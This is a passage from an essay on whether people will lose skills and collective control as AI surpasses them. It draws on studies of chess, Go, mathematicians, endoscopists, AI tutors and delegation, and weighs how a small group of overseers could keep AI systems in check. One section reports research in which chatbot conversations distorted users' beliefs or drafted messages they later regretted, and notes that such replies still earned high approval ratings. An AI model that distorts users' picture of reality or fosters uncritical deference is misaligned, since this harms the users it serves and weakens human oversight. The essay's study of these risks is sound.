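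That projection is not a reliable forecast, because the rate of decline has changed before and could change again. Bone and colleagues cite evidence that Americans have been reading less since the 1940s, but the decline can't have been 3% a year all along, since working backwards at that rate would have more than 180% of Americans reading in 1943. If the people who have stopped were the least enthusiastic, the remaining readers may be those who would read no matter what else was available, and the decline should level off. Readers now spend more time reading, which fits that explanation, but this would also be true for a while if the enthusiasts were simply the last to stop.

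## Whether skills survive machines that do the task better

The decline in reading doesn't show what happens to a skill once machines surpass people at it, because nobody gave up novels in response to a machine that read them better. People might lose interest in the skill, or they might keep enjoying it with a machine's help while slowly getting worse at doing it alone. Optimists could therefore be right that people will stay interested but wrong that they will stay capable. For example, a town's chess night could be well attended even if hardly anyone there could finish a game without an app.

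### Amateur music after the phonograph

The phonograph played far better than most families, though no better than a professional. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), John Philip Sousa, the most famous bandleader in America, predicted that children would stop caring about practice once a household could hear music without years of study. He thought it would then be "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely", along with the music teachers. He expected the desire for status to make things worse, because parents who used to send for a teacher when the neighbours' child began lessons now bought a rival player piano, which plays itself from a paper roll.

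Sousa had a financial interest in the dispute, since composers earned nothing from piano rolls and recordings. Warfield, in *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’*, describes the essay as part of Sousa's campaign to change the copyright law. Paul Cromelin, who also had a financial interest as vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, replied that recordings would encourage amateurs, because gifted people who were poor or lived far from a teacher could take singing lessons from them. Karpathy hopes AI tutors will do much the same.

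Amateur musicians have not disappeared. In the National Endowment for the Arts' 2012 survey, about 12% of American adults had played an instrument in the past year. Chorus America, an association of choirs that has an interest in reporting a high figure, estimated in 2019 that about one adult in six sang in a chorus. Cromelin was also right about some people. The jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke and generations of rock guitarists taught themselves by playing along with records.

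But Sousa was largely right about the piano in the parlour. Americans bought about 365,000 pianos in 1909, the trade's best year, or roughly forty for every ten thousand people. In the 2010s they bought between 30,000 and 40,000 new acoustic pianos a year, about one for every ten thousand. Some of the pianos sold in 1909 were player pianos, which played themselves, and many people have since chosen guitars or electronic keyboards instead. Radio, cars and television also competed for the time people had spent at the piano. Nobody in 1906 surveyed how many Americans could play, so we don't know how much amateur music as a whole changed. It probably declined, since a family that wanted music in 1890 needed somebody who could make it.

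If so, music fits the cautious version of the argument from diverse interests. Many people kept playing when they no longer had to play to hear music, but most people don't play. The phonograph left musicians in demand because somebody had to make the recordings, whereas machines that play chess and Go don't need a human performer.

### Chess and Go

People have kept playing chess even though machines now play it better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Chess.com, the largest chess website, grew from about 30 million accounts at the start of 2020 to 100 million in December 2022. Lockdowns, online streamers and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* had more to do with this growth than computers did. The number of accounts also overstates the number of regular players, since many people sign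 up, play a few games and never come back.

Chess organisers can protect human skill by banning the machine, which isn't possible for many other skills. Tournament players may study with a program, but they have to play without one. In correspondence chess, where players take days over each move, the international federation allows computer help, and nearly every game among the top players now ends in a draw. These players still need skill to get the most out of their programs, but it's a different skill from finding a good move.

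In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best Go players in history, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason, but he told The New York Times in 2024 that he had stopped enjoying the game.

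Lee's retirement is poor evidence about ordinary players, because hardly any of them ever expected to be the best. For them, the best machine is one more opponent they will never beat. Participation figures don't show much of an AI effect either. Japan's annual leisure survey counted more than ten million Go players in the early 1980s and about 2.5 million in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee. The number has since fallen below two million. Most of the decline happened while the best human players could still easily beat any computer, so AI can't have caused that part.

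Professional Go players, meanwhile, got better. In a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also more often made moves that nobody had made in the same position in the recorded games, and these new moves tended to be good.

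Lee complained to The New York Times that Go had lost much of the originality people used to admire in it since AI arrived. Both claims can be true, because a move that is new to the record may be the player's own idea or one that software suggested in training the week before. A player who got the move from software still has to know when to use it and what to do next, without help during the game. So Go is strong evidence that a superhuman machine can raise human skill, at least among professionals who train for hours a day and know that they will have to perform alone.

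### Mathematicians in 2026

Only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem, whereas chess players can always play another game. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the shock when OpenAI announced on 8 September that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". By late November the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, had also been proved. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, took about six weeks to produce a proof of about 17 million lines, which a computer checked before any human understood it.

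Between these two events, Anna Brandenberger, Aleksandra Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff of MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions.

 The table gives some of the answers, as reported by Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*:

| Subject of the question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
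|---|---|---|
| Own chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first two answers are mainly about being paid to do mathematics. One respondent described a university choosing between paying a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year and buying $2,000 of AI for a professor. Someone could expect the university to choose the AI and still plan to do mathematics every evening for pleasure.

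The drop in motivation is closer to losing the wish to do the work, and of these results it counts most against the optimists' view. But it is hard to separate from the pressures of the job market. A student who needs a publishable result has good reason to be less keen on a problem that AI may solve next week, and about three-quarters of respondents said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Fear of falling behind also pushes people into ways of working they don't enjoy. DeepTech reports that about 17% of respondents were spending $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

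Most respondents said they chose mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, and solving problems came only third. A machine that proves theorems leaves plenty to understand, yet more than half said they would leave the profession if the work came down to digesting and explaining AI's proofs. Some doubted that anyone would pay for this work. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound, the respondent said, but people who have never touched the rock in the valley won't understand why the bridge has to be there. This mathematician thinks understanding comes from the search, and Skepticus made the same point to Suits's Grasshopper.

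People chose whether to answer the survey, so the most worried may be over-represented, and the questions covered only a few bad months. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than twenty mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, many of whom were optimistic about their own work in the near future.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities judge mathematicians less by who proved what first and more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. This would give mathematics something like a chess tournament, where what a person can do without a machine still counts. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that nobody would stay in mathematics without enjoying the process. In an AI-run society, people who enjoyed it could carry on without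 worrying about tenure, but they would still need to enjoy it enough to get through the years of training that a career now helps to justify.

### Endoscopists with the machine switched off

A doctor can perform a procedure every day but get little practice at its hardest part if a machine does that part. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Researchers can measure deskilling, a fall in unaided performance, by checking how often the same doctors find adenomas when the system is off.

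In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that across these 1,443 colonoscopies, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Some of the missed growths could have become cancers.

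Such a large fall in three months is reason for caution as well as alarm. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the hospitals may have changed.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in all. They counted how often doctors found a growth at least five millimetres across:

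| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once it was turned off, they did no better or worse than before, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

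The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI in the last phase, and may have recovered any lost skill by practising. The Polish doctors performed their unaided procedures while AI was in routine use, as most doctors in an AI-run society would if they still performed any. It is fair to conclude that doctors *can* lose skill this way, but not that they generally do.

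### Asking for answers and asking for help

Endoscopists had their skill before AI arrived, but Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied people who were still learning. In their trial, published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without help. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI users finished the programming only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

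Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Programmers who handed the work over to it mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written scored 65% or more. But each of these groups contained only a handful of people, and because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, the curious ones who asked for explanations might have done better on any quiz.

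*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports larger experiments with the same problem. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People who had started with the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

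Part of that gap was an artefact of how the researchers chose whom to exclude. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, because weak students with AI could pass by copying. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing people beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

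*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* also compares people in this second experiment by how they said they had used the assistant. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who had never had AI. But people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring the assistant couldn't have improved their fractions, so they must have differed from the others from the start, even though the easy test beforehand hadn't shown it. The same may be true of those who asked for hints, so the comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't.

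*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. The first finding is a reason to doubt that people would limit their own use of help in an AI-run society, where it would cost almost nothing.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that the kind of help matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with only a textbook, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. The second version gave hints that teachers had written and withheld the answers. Its users did far better in practice than the textbook group and about as well in the exam.

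AI helps people learn a skill when they still do the part of the task that uses the skill, and replaces the skill when it does that part for them. A student learning fractions, for example, needs to choose and carry out the steps. A programmer who wants to learn to design software may lose little by letting AI write the code, but one who wants to learn to write code loses the practice.

People don't always have to struggle alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some of their 334 university students an AI tutor for a whole 25-minute study session and others the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone. Students with the tutor from the start scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the test. The students knew the test was coming and that good answers would earn a reward, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn. In the fraction experiments, people had no such reason,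 and their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 people who chose to compete on Codeforces, a programming site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and checked who qualified for two international contests that ban it. His results suggest that these contests screen out people who use AI instead of practising, but not those who use it alongside practice, even though both can produce identical work on the website. A society that looked only at finished work could therefore lose a skill without noticing, whereas supervised contests would reveal the loss.

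### Tutors in schools and universities

Karpathy's bet that people will study for pleasure depends on good AI tutors. Two large trials tested whether AI helps students learn. Their results are in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the Khan Academy website, which included a free AI tutor set up to coach rather than give answers. They could open the tutor with one click during their daily mathematics session, but they seldom did. The programme raised their mathematics results by only 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Even a full year of active participation would have produced a gain of only about 0.14. This gives some reason to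 doubt Karpathy's view, although the students were children in remedial lessons rather than adults who had chosen to learn Korean.

Teaching quality may no longer be the main obstacle to learning. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month Python course in which an AI tutor chose problems at the right level for each student, much as Karpathy's Korean teacher did for him. Those students did better on the final exam than students who got the problems in a fixed order. Good tutors can therefore make learning more efficient for people who turn up, but there is less evidence that they make people want to learn.

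A trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes at 19 universities, mostly American, had a better result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own tools and found that students did better, by 0.26 to 0.32, in supervised exams without AI. Some instructors built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers.

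Li and colleagues credit the success to instructors who knew their own students. That's plausible, but those instructors had also just thought hard about redesigning their courses, while the comparison group's instructors were still waiting their turn, so some of the gain may have come from the redesign rather than the AI. The average effect across classes could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51, so it may be much smaller than it looks. Students didn't become measurably more engaged or satisfied, and one instructor noticed that some used the tool a lot while the rest used it once.

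Another experiment suggests that structure matters more than access. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found the most encouraging results on a later test when the tutor was part of a routine that kept students on a topic until they had mastered it, though even these gains were only marginally significant. In the successful trials, someone other than the student had usually decided when to study, what to practise and when to take the exam. Adults in an AI-run society would have to arrange this themselves, or join a club or school that would do it for them.

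### Minutes and months

The fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes, the Polish study covered the three months before and after AI was introduced, and most of the university students had AI for a term. But enfeeblement is supposed to take decades. Over that time, skills could fade much further, or people could notice the loss and start practising again.

A simple model shows how much a short study could miss. Suppose a programmer forgets 10% of her skill every month, and gains 10 points a month if she does all her own work, so that she stays at 100. If she does only a share *p* of the work herself, her skill *S* after each month is

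*S*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9 × *S*ₙ + 10*p*.

If she hands half of the work to AI, her skill eventually settles at 50. After one month it is 95, and after three months it is about 86. A three-month study would therefore measure only about a quarter of the eventual loss, and a small one might not detect any. But if AI's explanations doubled what she learned from the work she still did, she would stay at 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for programming or any other skill.

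Companies have years of data on how people use AI, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these data mostly show people using skills they already have, not whether anyone is forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure new skills, but not on that scale. An experienced engineer who directs AI well could appear in the data as a great success, even though she developed her judgement before AI and her apprentice may never acquire it.

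Nearly everyone in these studies also grew up without capable AI. The Polish endoscopists had performed thousands of colonoscopies without it, and the programmers in Anthropic's trial already knew how to program. Even the schoolchildren in Tennessee had learned to read and count before they used a chatbot. The first children who could have had an AI system's help with everything since they learned to talk are still toddlers.

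## Whether people keep decisions, and whether a capable few are enough

Children who grow up with capable AI may still learn to read a budget or work out how much water a reservoir should release. But these skills give them no collective control if they let AI systems make the decisions anyway. The argument from diverse interests depends on many people liking to have a say for its own sake. Economists have measured how much money people give up to decide for themselves, and researchers now have some evidence of what people do when an AI system offers to decide for them.

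### What people will pay to decide for themselves

In Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on somebody else. Each of them looked briefly at ten questions from a quiz she would take later and ten from a partner's quiz, and estimated the chance of a right answer to each. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. If she gave herself a probability *p* of success and her partner a probability *q*, betting on herself cost her, on average,

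$20 × (*q* − *p*).

Someone who put her own chance at 60% and her partner's at 65% would therefore give up $1 by betting on herself.

Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, while people with the same beliefs who cared only about money would have done so 56.4% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected winnings. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) found a similar preference with a different task.

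Participants varied a lot around the averages. In an earlier version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay for control, and some would pay to avoid it. People do differ in how much they like deciding, as optimists say, but only a minority of this group clearly valued it enough to pay.

The premium may be higher in ordinary life than in the experiment, where the screen reminded participants of their own estimates and so made it embarrassing to pick the worse bet. A separate group who never gave estimates bet on themselves more often. But some of that extra betting was probably overconfidence. The earlier version attributes about two-thirds of the excess betting on oneself to people overrating their own chances, and a third to a wish for control. Overconfidence is a poor basis for collective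 control, because people may lose that confidence once a machine has been right often enough.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value authority over a decision that also affects someone else. Participants could keep the right to choose a project that affected both themselves and a partner, or hand that right to the partner. The experiment found the point at which each participant was indifferent between the two. Each option then amounted to a gamble, and participants later put a price on both gambles with no decision attached. They valued the gamble that came from giving up the right about 17% more highly, so they must have been sacrificing roughly that much to keep it.

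These premiums are large enough to matter between people of similar ability, but too small to matter when a machine is much better. Suppose someone will give up to 15% of her expected winnings to decide for herself, and an AI system makes the right choice 95% of the time. She keeps the decision only if she would be right at least 81% of the time. If she would be right 70% of the time, deciding for herself would reduce her expected winnings by 26%, so she lets the AI decide.

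Wealth might instead make people more willing to keep decisions for themselves. A person who already has everything she needs can afford to lose 26% of a small prize, just as rich people today pay to sail across an ocean when they could fly. This makes people more likely to keep choosing their own holidays and investments. Wealth is less of a reason to keep public decisions, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. Few residents would insist on releasing the reservoir's water themselves if their mistakes flooded the neighbours.

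### Whether people hold on to decisions more tightly when the other party is a machine

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could hand decisions to an AI system or to a person. They handed over too few to either, even after learning that both would do better than they would. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, which counts against the common assumption that a dislike of machines will keep humans in charge.

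It is encouraging for optimists that the reluctance seems to come from wanting to decide, and not from a suspicion of AI that would fade with familiarity. Less encouragingly, people give up decisions more easily when no other human takes charge of them, perhaps because handing a choice to a machine feels less like obeying someone.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were also much more likely to delegate to the AI when they thought it was more likely to be right. In one version of the experiment, they changed their minds about the AI only about half as much as the evidence justified. That might slow the handover of decisions as AI improves, but it wouldn't stop it.

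People may be especially keen to give up decisions that are unpleasant to make. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people in all. Participants chose between two real charitable donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but they could switch to a $7 donation of vitamin A supplements for seven children. One choice in ten took effect. Before choosing, some participants could pass the decision to another participant, and others could pass it to an AI system. Those who passed it on would never learn the result.

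Participants delegated the decision significantly more often when an AI system would make it. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people convince themselves that the machine is competent because they want to avoid responsibility.

Councillors who have to close either a rehearsal hall or a clinic may hand the decision to the planning system, even if they are clever, energetic and able to decide, because somebody will be angry whatever they do. Voters would not necessarily punish them for delegating. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of recent experiments, describes one in which people treated a delegator more leniently after a bad outcome if a machine had failed, but not if a person had.

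People can respond badly when someone delegates a decision, though. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, but borrowers were less likely to repay when a lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender hadn't put in much effort. Residents might feel the same about a council that never makes its own decisions, so politicians who still make their own could campaign on that.

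### What people hand to assistants and agents

These experiments involved small sums and lasted about an hour. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about their own lives. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from finding a recipe to coping with emotional distress, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it.

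| Share of the task for the AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

People wanted AI to do the most in travel and communication, and the least in mental health and emotional support, where 32% of the answers were "none". The answers varied by task as much as by person, which suggests that hardly anyone wants to delegate everything or nothing. But all participants had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it, so the general public probably wants to delegate less.

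Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often like AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant, for example, wanted an assistant to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming any. But when people described in their own words how the AI should do a task, they explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of their answers. Others may have taken that right for granted, since the survey didn't ask about it directly.

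The survey also allows a rough comparison of how enjoying a task and trusting the AI relate to wanting automation. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who trusted the AI one point more wanted about 0.47 points more automation, while people who worried one point more that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted about 0.08 points less. These are correlations, and people may say they trust a system because they already want to use it. But if the pattern holds, a modest rise in trust would outweigh a large attachment to doing things oneself.

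People can now act on these wishes. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. On 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

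Ten million is fast growth, but less than 3% of the two countries' population, and setting up an account doesn't show how much anyone delegates. Someone who lets an agent reorder printer ink loses nothing important, but it would matter more if she let the agent decide which friends to write to and what to tell them.

The best evidence on that kind of delegation comes from conversations with Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another is David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

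- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- their actions don't fit their values.

Disempowerment in this sense is narrower than a loss of personal agency. A woman who lets an assistant run her life exactly as she would wish isn't disempowered, although she does very little for herself. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

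A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations that *could* disempower the user. They had another AI model grade the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. Severe examples were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe examples of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

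In some of the worst cases, users asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some of these users wrote that the message "wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their intuition. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

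In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average only when users had visibly acted against their own values or judgement. When users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings might reflect a weakness in training AI on short-term approval, or "a robust human desire to defer".

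That last possibility should worry optimists, but the low rates count in their favour. If most people wanted a machine to run their lives, far more than one conversation in a thousand should show it, since they could already ask Claude. It is unclear from the study whether the habit is growing. Worrying conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The data also didn't link conversations from the same user, so someone who consulted Claude about one small decision every day for a year would have looked harmless.

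### Letting AI into public decisions

People are also beginning to use AI when they vote. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue or planned to. Most of them were presumably looking for information. A voter who asks AI what a ballot measure would do is still deciding, and may decide better, but one who asks it how to vote has given up her small share of collective control, and her ballot doesn't show that she has.

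Survey results are mixed on whether people would let AI govern. In 2021 Spain's IE University asked people whether they would give some of their national parliament's seats to an AI system. Across the European countries it surveyed, 51% of respondents were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans said AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country.

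Many of the Europeans may have been judging their politicians rather than AI, which was far less capable in 2021. Irlenbusch describes a similar effect in hiring. When a technology company told applicants that AI would assess them, the share of women who completed their applications rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women only needed to think the AI was fairer than the usual interviewer. If people compare AI with politicians they despise, support for handing public decisions to AI could grow quickly after a few scandals, even in a country where many people like running things.

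So people's desire for personal agency is only weak evidence that they will keep collective control. People like to decide, but most will sacrifice only a little for it, and they are most willing to give up the painful decisions that politics consists of. But in nearly all of this evidence, some people kept their decisions when others didn't, so a society might remain under human control if those people could act for the rest.

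### What a capable few would need

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to change those goals, to find out what is happening and intervene, and to cope with whatever gets in the way. If several groups are involved, their goals must also be reasonably well aligned. Applied to a minority that watches over AI systems for everybody else, this suggests four conditions:

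1. They understand the systems well enough to judge them without relying on the systems' own account.
2. The law entitles them to set the systems' goals and to refuse what the systems propose.
3. They have a way to overrule the systems that works in practice, and essential services keep running when they use it.
4. Everyone else can find out what they have done and replace them.

Suppose the town with the reservoir has 5,000 adults and appoints thirty of them to oversee its AI systems. If each overseer has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Differences between people help because they lead the overseers to look at different parts of the plan.

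If all thirty ask the same AI adviser what to look for, they may notice the same things, and the chance could fall towards 10%. Irlenbusch cites an experiment in which working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgements more alike, so the group gained less from having many members. Overseers would need to do some checking separately and without AI help.

They would also have to be right when they objected, which gets harder as the systems improve. Suppose the AI systems make 1,000 decisions a year and 10 of them are bad. Capable overseers might stop eight of the bad decisions and only 5% of the 990 good ones. They would still stop about 50 good decisions, so roughly six in every seven of their interventions would be mistaken. Irlenbusch reports a similar problem in a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana. AI alone did better than people assisted by AI, because the human evaluators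 ignored its recommendations and went back to their own erratic grading.

After a few years of this, residents would have good reason to abolish the overseers. The best answer is that the overseers shouldn't spend their time looking for technical mistakes. A small group could instead concentrate on the town's goals and on a few decisions that would be hard to reverse. Whether the town needs a rehearsal hall more than a clinic depends on what its people want, and a system isn't qualified to decide that because it has an excellent record of forecasting floods. The group would still need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a calculation included a choice about goals, such as how many clinic visits the planning system treats as equal to one concert.

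The overseers also need a reason to speak up. They will be blamed if they overrule the system and the town floods, but they can blame the system if they approve its plan and the plan goes wrong. An overseer who wants to avoid blame will therefore approve everything. Irlenbusch concludes that human oversight corrects errors only when people have information the system lacks, an incentive to use it and the authority to challenge the system. Many arrangements that keep a "human in the loop" provide only the authority.

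### Skills that organisations keep on purpose

An order to switch off the reservoir system is useless if nobody can run the reservoir without it. Chin and colleagues make a similar point with a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. A minority that wanted to be able to overrule AI systems would have to maintain some skills that society didn't normally use, and a few organisations already do this.

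Airline pilots are the best-known case, because autopilots do most of the flying. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew put it into a stall, didn't recognise what was wrong, and crashed about four minutes later. All 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Since 2019 its rules have also required airlines to train pilots in simulators to handle stalls and to fly by hand when the speed readings are unreliable.

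Regulators have to choose carefully which skills to protect. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks. This small study suggests that people overseeing AI should regularly work out answers themselves before they see the machine's, not just practise switching it off.

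An organisation can drop a fallback skill and later want it back, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation. The Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn it in the late 1990s, because satellites gave a ship's position far more accurately than a sextant could. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, at first for only a few hours of teaching, because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Sharma and colleagues are right that an ordinary driver loses no power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but a navy can, because someone else may be able to disable the system it depends on.

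Relearning was easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, which its students needed for their licences. Like the Baffin Islanders who retaught the Inughuit to build kayaks, the merchant sailors kept a skill that others had dropped, but they kept it because of an exam. A society worried about enfeeblement could deliberately do the same by requiring some people to pass an unaided test in water management or public budgeting every few years. This would be more reliable than hoping enough people take up the subject as a hobby, because it wouldn't depend on anyone enjoying it.

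These examples are limited because pilots and navigators need only do an adequate job until the emergency is over, and people know what an adequate job looks like. A ship's officer with a sextant can work out the ship's position to within a couple of miles. Nobody knows whether thirty people could run a city's hospitals, power and transport adequately for even a week after AI systems had spent fifty years redesigning them. To keep that possible, the city would have to design those services so that people could still run a simpler version, and accept some lost efficiency every year. Airlines and navies accept similar losses because they fear crashes and enemies. A society in which nothing had gone wrong for decades would be tempted to give up the simpler version.

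### Control by a few, and everyone else

If a capable minority met the first three conditions, people would be in charge of the machines, but most people might have no more say than before. Chin and colleagues observe that control is relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. Marta, whose rehearsal hall the planning system closed, could now appeal to thirty strangers who understood the system. If they turned her down and she could not remove them, she would have gained very little.

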